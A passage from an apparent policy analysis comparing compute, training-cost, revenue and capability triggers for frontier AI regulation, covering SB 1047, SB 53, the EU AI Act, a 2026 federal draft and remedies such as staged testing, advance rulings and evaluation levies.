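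Senator Wiener replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so universities and start-ups would not have to comply. He also pointed out that legislators had already amended the shutdown requirement to cover only copies that the developer controlled, which excluded weights that other people had downloaded.

This addressed the concern about academics as developers and the specific complaint about shutdown, but it did not fully address the concern about academics as users. A company that published the weights of a covered model would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including harm from modified copies, so it might have decided that keeping the weights private was safer.

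However, the bill would have had little immediate effect on open models. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the bill's threshold. A capability threshold at GPT-4's level would have covered later open-weight models trained with even less compute, so Li's argument about users is stronger against a capability threshold than against the bill she criticised.

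Laws can also affect academics through contracts. A federal bill drafted in 2026 would impose duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. UIDP, an organisation for university-industry partnerships, expects that universities could still notice the effects in procurement and research agreements.

Biologists can ask AI agents to write code and run biological design software, but interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards on commercial models already often block harmless work. If a law led developers to add stricter safeguards, academics could lose useful help even though they had no legal duties. Developers could reduce that loss by giving verified researchers wider access.

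## Triggers known in advance: compute, training cost and revenue

Legislators can avoid most of the objection by basing the trigger on a figure that developers can find in their own plans or accounts. A university that knows how much computing it can afford, or a start-up that knows what it earned last year, can tell that it is exempt without running tests. However, compute, training cost and revenue do not measure what a model can do.

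### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, needs only the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in the developer's plan. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024, fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

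| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token (N) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes, almost four times over | No, about a third of it |
| Above 10^26? | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. A developer that put the total into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was above the EU's threshold.

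Reinforcement learning makes the estimate less certain. The model has to generate its own attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and then train on them, at about six. DeepSeek-V3 would need to generate and train on roughly 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than it was trained on in its main run, so its developer could safely ignore this uncertainty. A developer that plans to finish the main run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving can't be as sure of staying below 10^25.

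Training compute can also be estimated from chip hours, which outsiders can check against cloud bills or chip records. Meta reported using 30.84 million Nvidia H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the formula's estimate is right, they ran at about 35 per cent of full speed, which is plausible for a run of that size.

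Developers can easily estimate training compute in advance, so they can also easily stay just below a compute threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on 16.7 trillion tokens. If the developer stops at 16 trillion, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the model's loss will be less than 0.001 higher. The developer would give up almost nothing, unlike the French firms that gave up growth to stay at 49 employees.

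### Training cost

Training cost is also known from the plan, and legislators can set a cost threshold that small companies cannot reach. California's SB 1047 used one for this purpose, alongside a compute threshold.

Measuring training cost requires accounting choices that measuring compute does not. The computing for Llama 3.1 405B cost $62 million at $2 per chip-hour and $123 million at $4, so a $100 million threshold would cover the model only at the higher price. Meta owned many of its chips, so there was no rental bill from which to take the price.

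Legislators also have to decide which work to include in the training cost. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. A law that counted only the final run would let a company move spending into experiments. If the law counted everything, companies would have to divide shared costs between models and would have trouble predicting the total.

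### An executive order and the AI Act

Two of the best-known compute thresholds come from rules that define their target by capability. One of these rules, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, targeted "dual-use foundation models". It defined them as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. Models with safeguards still met the definition.

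A company could not have applied that definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and included temporary ones. The general temporary condition for models was training compute of more than 10^26 operations.

The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of this size would take about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Its owner could tell when buying the chips that the order applied, before anyone had designed a model to train on them. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 and kept the 10^26 figure, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

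The EU's AI Act gives compute a more lasting role. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore evidence of capability, and the procedure in Article 52 allows for the evidence to be wrong:

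- The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, points out that providers allocate computing in advance and so can know this before training ends.
- With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays covered.
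- The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users.
- A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

A developer above the threshold knows that the rules cover its model unless it seeks an exemption, in which case it must pay for the evidence. A developer well below the threshold can still find its model covered unexpectedly. The presumption does not apply to Kimi K2.5, for example, but the Commission could consider designating it because its test results are close to GPT-5's. Read literally, Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission if tests show high-impact capabilities in a model below 10^25 FLOP.

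The Commission can change the threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. This lets it respond to better training methods without a new statute, but a company planning several years ahead has to allow for the threshold changing.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. A graduate student who fine-tunes an open-weight model uses far less than that.

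### State laws

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, compute determines which developers are covered and revenue determines how much they must do. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Frontier developers include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, so a company can tell from its training plan whether it is covered.

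SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and to report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. Capability doesn't determine which companies the law covers, but large developers must set their own capability thresholds.

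Legislators narrowed the bill in three ways before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which removed the heavier duties for companies between the two figures. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which an earlier version would have introduced in 2030. Both changes reduced compliance costs. Finally, legislators excluded all models below the compute threshold, which spared small developers the cost of finding out whether the law covered them but left capable small models outside it.

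The previous year's revenue is easy to verify but slow to reflect growth. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuning. The compute total includes the original training run and any later changes that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is uncertain whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original run. If so, a firm could become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune an open-weight model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

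From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Companies therefore get more warning than under the EU's system, but an outdated threshold may last longer.

New York's RAISE Act now has much the same structure, with the same compute threshold and revenue line. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, combined compute with training cost. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. That clause would have addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, but a developer would have needed to know whether the model whose outputs it used for training was a frontier model, and companies often keep their models' compute figures secret.

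Illinois' SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a federal discussion draft that would put duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought these provisions drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others.

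### What compute misses

Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to be useful. At the time, Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere had a stake in how governments regulated models, although compute thresholds tend to favour developers of smaller models.

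Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, did better on a public set of benchmarks than Falcon 180B, which came out the year before and has over 22 times as many parameters. Comparing models by size exaggerates the problem, because developers often train small models on more text. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. The better model used about a fifth as much compute, which is still a large error for a law that treats compute as a measure of capability.

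The gap has since appeared in models that matter to regulators. DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly outscored GPT-4 using a fifth of the compute. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a fixed compute threshold would cover the first companies to reach that capability but miss many of those that followed.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is a faster way to produce a capable model below the threshold. In 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with a long run of reinforcement learning, it solved 47 per cent.

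DeepSeek did not need much compute for this. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.015 per cent of the EU's threshold. Adding Alibaba's original training run brings the total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold. A count of the small model's own training leaves out other compute, most of which went into R1, the teacher model.

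Compute used to run a model does not count towards a training threshold either. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly 7.4 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A million such attempts would use about 0.02 per cent as much compute as training the model did. That many attempts can make a large difference on a hard problem, but they would hardly change the total even if the law included them. Legislators could count the compute used to run a model separately, but it varies between users and nobody knows it before release.

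Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators should then use other evidence, including capability evaluations, to decide which safeguards those models need. On this view, it doesn't matter much if a harmless model crosses the threshold, because its developer can avoid the heavier duties by showing that it is harmless.

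This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover too much, at least where the law allows exemptions. The AI Act allows them only in exceptional cases. SB 53 has none, so a large developer above the threshold has to publish its framework even if its models prove harmless.

The reply is less convincing for models that the threshold misses. A filter has to let dangerous models through to the next stage, and a distilled model at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP never reaches that stage. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but a training run at 10^24 FLOP cost only about $1 million at 2024 prices, so many small companies would then have to pay for the second stage.

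### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whichever models they build. American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way because their risky products change quickly.

They object to model-based triggers partly because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities also depend on how much computing power people use to run them. A definition based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date, and they expect a regulator to struggle to update it. They also reject rules based on use because they think such rules can discourage customers from adopting AI and so burden developers indirectly.

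A company-based law addresses premise 2 almost completely, because a developer can check its own size before training, and its duties don't begin or end each time it modifies a model. The law can also cover a company's internal work before release, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A law that applies to companies rather than individual models can also cover a large company's small models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a compute threshold at that level would not cover it. A law that covered OpenAI as a company could require it to assess every model it considered risky.

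The approach does not cover small companies with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim it should be the only kind of AI regulation, and they leave narrow systems, such as facial recognition, to other rules. But a general-purpose model that a small company distils from a large one would still not be covered.

Legislators must also choose how to measure company size. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argues for revenue. The argument is that a start-up may spend most of its investors' money on one training run before it has any customers. A compute or cost threshold treats that start-up like an established company, while revenue shows whether it has income to pay for compliance. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from a law that exempted them, however much they had raised.

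Revenue is a poor guide to what a research company can build. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would have exempted it. A threshold for research spending would address this, because training frontier models is expensive whether or not the company has revenue.

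Anthropic has favoured triggers based on either revenue or spending since 2025. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the company suggested covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid burdening start-ups and smaller developers whose models posed little risk of catastrophe.

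### The federal draft of 2026

A dispute in Washington in late 2026 showed how much depends on the way legislators combine these triggers. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for a federal law. The framework would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

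Anthropic says these thresholds are meant to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and it bases them on what it currently takes to train such models. Under its framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense".

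Politico published a leaked draft bill on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which include testing models for serious risks, publishing safety plans and submitting to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion.

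David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the compute threshold the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

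He is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a frontier amount of compute. At 2024 prices, a run of that size costs about $10 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework would cover a start-up only if it also passed the revenue or spending line. This table compares the framework with SB 53 using invented companies, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
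|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $80 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Seller of coding tools | 2 × 10^25 | $700 million | $300 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
| Mid-sized developer | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $600 million | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Efficient developer | 6 × 10^24 | $600 million | $400 million | Not covered | Not covered |

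Sacks's warning fits the seller of coding tools best. Successful software companies that used to rely on other developers' models may start training their own, and a $20 million training run would bring this company under the framework. With $700 million in revenue, it is an established company, though not a frontier laboratory. A $1 million evaluation of its model would equal 0.14 per cent of that revenue.

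Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP would exempt all five companies, including the laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and keep the law focused on the most advanced models of the time. But the compute needed to reach a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, falls over time, so if legislators are worried about such a capability, the threshold should fall too. Sacks and Anthropic therefore disagree partly about whether the law should cover only the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger.

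The framework also leaves unclear whether its rules cover small models from large companies. Its scope clause covers developers, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary for the public, limits the rules to models above 10^25 FLOP. Under the summary's version, OpenAI would be covered but its gpt-oss-120b would not be. Distilled models could be exempt for the same reason. The framework treats distillation mainly as a threat to the companies whose models are copied, and it would have those companies report distillation attempts to the government.

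Most of the criticism from people who wanted stricter rules concerned matters other than who would be covered. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft made it very hard to block a dangerous model and set no standards for evaluators. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. thezvi collected other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan, who had argued for regulating companies, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

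Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. His reply, which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, addresses four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold: that the draft overrode too much state law, made models too hard to block, set its risk thresholds too high and took too little account of the summer's incidents. He promised to change the wording on state law and to keep working on other parts.

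State law does affect coverage, however, because the draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Hashim. If it also used the framework's scope, the mid-sized developer in the table could lose its basic duties under SB 53 without gaining any federal ones, even though its largest model used 20 times the federal compute threshold. Legislators could close this gap by keeping state rules in force for companies the federal law did not cover.

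On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for stronger measures. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wanted evaluators embedded in AI companies and a government power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

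A waiting period costs a company far more than publishing a report does, especially if the company has one product and limited cash. That cost strengthens Sacks's case for a narrow scope, but the revenue and spending thresholds protect small companies better than a higher compute threshold would. They exempt a start-up even when it trains a large model, and they don't need to be raised each time the leading laboratories use more compute.

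### The triggers compared

The ratings for closeness to risk follow Heim and Koessler for compute and capability. The others are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Known when | Cost to determine | Closeness to risk | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At the planning stage, with some doubt if reinforcement learning is open-ended | Almost nothing | Medium, and weaker as training methods improve | Exempts them until the threshold becomes cheap to reach |
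| Training cost | At the planning stage, if the law specifies prices and what to count | Low; some accounting work | Low to medium | Exempts them, including those that train efficiently |
| Company revenue | Before planning, from last year's accounts | Almost nothing, unless the law counts only AI revenue | Low | Exempts them even if their models are dangerous |
| Company research spending | Before planning, from budgets and accounts | Low; companies must separate AI from other research | Low to medium | Exempts them, but can reach well-funded start-ups with no sales |
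| Capability | After training, except for models far from the threshold | From under $100 to over $1 million | Medium to high | Can burden them with tests, but finds dangerous models that the other triggers miss |

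## Making capability rules cheaper and more predictable

A capability trigger can cover dangerous models that compute, cost and revenue thresholds miss, so legislators may want to keep one if they can reduce its drawbacks. Most available remedies make testing cheaper or shift its cost to someone else. Fewer let a developer know, before training, whether the law will cover its model.

### Testing in stages

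The cheap first round of tests that could spare a small company a full evaluation can also work for a whole industry. Using it this way weakens premises 3 and 4, because most developers would never have to pay for the expensive tests. The cheap tests have limits, because evaluations vary in the strength of their evidence as well as in cost, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

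For example, suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A full evaluation costs $1 million and is always correct, so testing every model costs $1 billion. If officials test only the 50 models above a compute threshold, the cost falls to $50 million and they find 18 of the 20 dangerous models.

Officials could then run a $5,000 automated screen on each of the other 950 models, for $4.75 million in total. Suppose the screen flags one of the two dangerous models they missed, along with 5 per cent of the 948 harmless ones, or about 47. Full evaluations of these 48 models would cost about $48 million. That would bring total spending to about $103 million, and officials would have found 19 of the 20 dangerous models.

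Adding the screen therefore costs $53 million to find one more dangerous model, and most of the money goes on false alarms. Making the screen free would save less than $5 million. Officials could save more by giving the flagged models a $50,000 intermediate test. If it cleared four fifths of the harmless models without clearing the dangerous one, the total would fall to about $68 million.

Whether the screen is worth $53 million depends on how much harm one missed model could do. If the model could cause $500 million of damage that finding it would prevent, the screen is worth the money when the chance of that damage is above about 11 per cent.

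The result changes if dangerous models become common below the compute threshold, which may happen as training methods improve. Suppose 190 of the 950 smaller models are dangerous instead of two. The screen still flags half of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest.

| Method | Cost with 2 dangerous models below the threshold | Dangerous models found | Cost with 190 below the threshold | Dangerous models found |
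|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every model | $1 billion | 20 of 20 | $1 billion | 208 of 208 |
| Compute threshold, then full evaluation | $50 million | 18 of 20 | $50 million | 18 of 208 |
| The same, plus a screen for smaller models | $103 million | 19 of 20 | $188 million | 113 of 208 |

The compute threshold alone now misses more than nine tenths of the dangerous models. The screen is now good value, at about $1.5 million for each extra dangerous model it finds, but it still misses 95. Officials would need a better screen or a lower compute threshold.

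But better algorithms and cheaper computing also bring developers with fewer resources above a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to raise the threshold if the models above it turn out to pose little risk.

Even a fixed threshold will cover more models each year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. At $1 million each, full evaluations would cost about $30 million for the 2027 models and over $200 million for the 2030 models.

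Staged testing does less to make the rules predictable (premise 2). Under a compute threshold alone, the developers of the 950 smaller models know before training that they are exempt, but with the screen, each faces a small chance of a $1 million bill and of duties it didn't plan for. Larger developers would have more certainty under Heim and Koessler's suggestion to base precautionary safeguards on compute, then let developers drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. A developer above the threshold could then budget for the safeguards from the start.

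### Margins below the threshold

A safety margin helps with the uncertainty in premise 1. Officials clear a model only if its score is well below the dangerous level, which leaves room for test errors and later improvements to the model. Food additive regulators commonly set a similar margin by dividing the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100, because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people are more sensitive than others.

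Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, test errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, and later improvements could add up to 8 points. To keep the chance of clearing a model that will pass 60 below 5 per cent, officials should clear only models that score below:

60 − 8 − 1.645 × 4 = 45.4

The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5 per cent of errors are larger than 1.645 standard deviations in one direction.

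A margin protects the public but makes planning harder for developers. Suppose a developer's forecasts of its own scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the limit is 60, the developer can be 95 per cent sure of clearance when it forecasts a score of about 50 or lower. If a margin reduces the limit to 45.4, the forecast must be about 35.5 or lower. Developers with forecasts between 35.5 and 50 therefore lose that assurance.

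Legislators can limit this harm by imposing only light duties on models within the margin. For instance, a model that scored 50 might need a more thorough test, while only models that scored above 60 would need safeguards. An early version of California's SB 1047 was stricter, because a developer whose model fell within the margin lost its exemption from most of the bill's duties.

The size of the margin is also hard to choose. The 8-point estimate for later improvements is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast such gains for dangerous capabilities. If the margin is too large, most models will fall inside it and the cheap test will clear almost none.

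### Models no more capable than existing ones

If a new model can't do anything dangerous that a released model can't already do, a full evaluation may add little. An equivalence exemption lets the developer compare the two models instead. The exemption weakens premises 3 and 4. It also helps a little with premise 2, because developers can often predict how a model will rank against others better than they can predict whether it will have a particular skill.

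SB 1047 had an exemption of this kind until June 2024. A similar idea came up in Washington two years later, after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. David Sacks wrote that it was meant only for "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for incremental new versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

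A comparison can still need a lot of testing. Suppose a new model and an existing one both succeed on 30 per cent of hacking tasks. A tester would need about 1,000 independent tasks for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new model is no more than 5 percentage points better. With 70 tasks, the number in the UK AI Security Institute's set of short hacking tests, the tester could show only that it is no more than about 19 points better.

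Small differences can also add up. If each exempt model is allowed to score 2 points more than the last one, ten releases could raise the score by 20 points without a full evaluation. Officials can prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with a fully tested one. They also have to compare each dangerous skill separately, because two models with the same average score may differ greatly in biology.

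Equally capable models can pose different risks. An existing model may be acceptable only because of safeguards that a new one with open weights would lack, so the exemption would have to account for how developers release their models.

Another option is to compare models with the most capable current ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent examination of AI companies, treats a model as frontier if it is within a year of the state of the art. A developer whose methods are several years old could be confident that it was exempt. The best open-weight models would be covered, since they are only months behind. But a model would no longer be covered once the state of the art moved more than a year ahead, even if it could still help someone make a pathogen.

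### Designation by a regulator

Under a designation system, the law covers a model only after a public body decides that it should. The regulator has to show that the model has a dangerous capability, or at least that there is enough evidence to act, rather than the developer having to prove that it lacks one. The European Commission can already designate models below the AI Act's compute threshold.

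Designation weakens premises 3 and 4. If a regulator pays for the evaluation in the earlier investment example, the firm trains its model whenever the probability of coverage is below 2/3, rather than only when it is below 1/2. The firm is still uncertain about compliance costs, so designation does little about premise 2.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 combines designation with voluntary testing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a process in which a developer may submit a model to the government, which tests its hacking ability. If officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could do the government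 tests alongside their other preparations for release.

According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order has no compute threshold, so it is one of the few official schemes that rely on measured capability alone, although developers can choose not to take part.

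Developers cannot look up the threshold, because the benchmarking process is classified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that smaller AI companies and academic researchers will have no way to know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, though she accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but in a mandatory one it would make premise 2 true even for a developer that could forecast its model's score perfectly.

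A regulator could publish the threshold and the type of test while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do. It would also need to identify the models worth testing. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but a regulator needs the developer's cooperation, or a legal right of access, to test a closed one before release.

### Advance rulings

Businesses often face a similar problem with tax. In the United States, a company that is unsure how tax law applies to a planned transaction can pay the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling. The ruling normally binds the agency if the company described the facts accurately and carries out the transaction as described.

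An AI regulator could offer the same service. A developer would submit its planned compute, its training data and results from small models, and the regulator would decide whether the law would cover the finished model. This is the only remedy here that directly addresses premise 2. The firm in the investment example wouldn't train a model that had a 0.7 probability of being covered, because it would expect to lose $0.2 million. If a ruling reduced that probability to 0.2, the firm would expect to make $2.8 million.

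However, a regulator can't forecast dangerous capabilities any better than the science allows, but it can make a firm promise about conditions the developer controls. For example, it could rule in advance that a model will be exempt if the developer trains it with less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP and no virology data. If the exemption also depends on the final test score, the developer still can't be sure the model will qualify. An advance ruling therefore gives certainty mainly by replacing the capability trigger with one based on inputs for that developer.

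Legislators would have to decide what happens if the regulator's ruling on a model is wrong. If the ruling protected the model permanently, the public would bear the risk of a dangerous one. If the regulator could cancel the ruling at any time, lenders would give it little weight. A compromise would protect the developer from penalties for what it had already done but require safeguards from the date the error was discovered.

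Arnold and Bernardo discuss a related tool, a process for exempting models that a law already covers. Legislators can choose whether the developer certifies its own exemption or needs approval from a third party or regulator, whether the exemption is permanent, and whether it follows a formula or a flexible set of factors. A model might qualify if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a particular risk. Such an exemption shortens the time a developer must comply, but the developer can't count on it before training.

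### Testing at public expense

When a government pays for evaluations, small developers and universities don't have to, which addresses premise 4. Government testers also have no commercial reason to prefer a low score. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test advanced models, including open-weight ones, and developers have given them access to some models before release.

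Neither is currently large enough to test every model. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That amount would not pay for the staged programme in the example above, which costs $103 million. It would pay for the version that tests only the 50 models above the compute threshold, leaving $34 million for CAISI's other work.

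A shortage of specialists may limit testing more than money does, because public funding doesn't create more experts in fields that have only a few. A small company could wait months for a free test while a rival with its own experts released a similar model. The law would therefore need a deadline for testing, and a rule on whether a developer could release its model if the testers missed it.

Governments can also provide computing power for testing. California's SB 53 created a consortium to set up a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Free computing would help with agent benchmarks, but much less with red-teaming or laboratory trials.

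US federal testing was still voluntary in late November 2026. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* mentions congressional proposals to require evaluations before release, but none had become law. Voluntary testing is a poor basis for a capability trigger because a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test.

### Shared tests and scaled fees

Sharing a test among developers spreads the cost of creating it, but does not reduce the work that experts must repeat for each model. The answers are also more likely to leak into training data as more developers use the same questions, so a shared test needs questions that are kept secret and regularly replaced.

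Scaled fees go further by spreading the cost of the evaluations too. Developers pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund pays for the tests each model needs. Suppose the 50 developers above the compute threshold in the staged example have training budgets of $500 million each, and the other 950 have $5 million each. A levy of about 0.35 per cent on all training budgets would raise the full $103 million.

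| | Developer with a $500 million budget | Developer with a $5 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if each pays for its own tests | $1 million | $5,000, or $1,005,000 if the screen flags its model |
| Cost under the levy | $1.7 million | $17,000 |

The levy works like insurance. Most small developers would pay more than the screen alone would cost, but none would face a bill equal to 20 per cent of its budget. A developer can calculate the levy before training, so it removes the uncertainty about evaluation costs, though not about whether the duties will apply.

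The US Food and Drug Administration already charges companies to review new drugs. Its fee for a major application is more than $4 million, but a company with fewer than 500 employees can usually get a waiver for its first application. AI fees would be better based on training cost or research spending than on headcount.

Large developers may object to paying for tests of their competitors' models. A regulator that depends on their fees may also become reluctant to offend them. Legislators can reduce that risk by setting the levy in law, so that the companies can't negotiate it with the regulator.

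### The EU's chemicals law

The EU combined several of these remedies in REACH, its 2006 regulation on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data. The amount of data depends mainly on tonnage:

| Yearly amount per company | Main safety information |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | Physical properties and basic tests of toxicity |
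| 10 to 100 tonnes | The same, plus further short-term tests and a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | The same, plus longer studies, such as 90-day tests on animals |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | The same, plus further studies of long-term effects and of reproduction |

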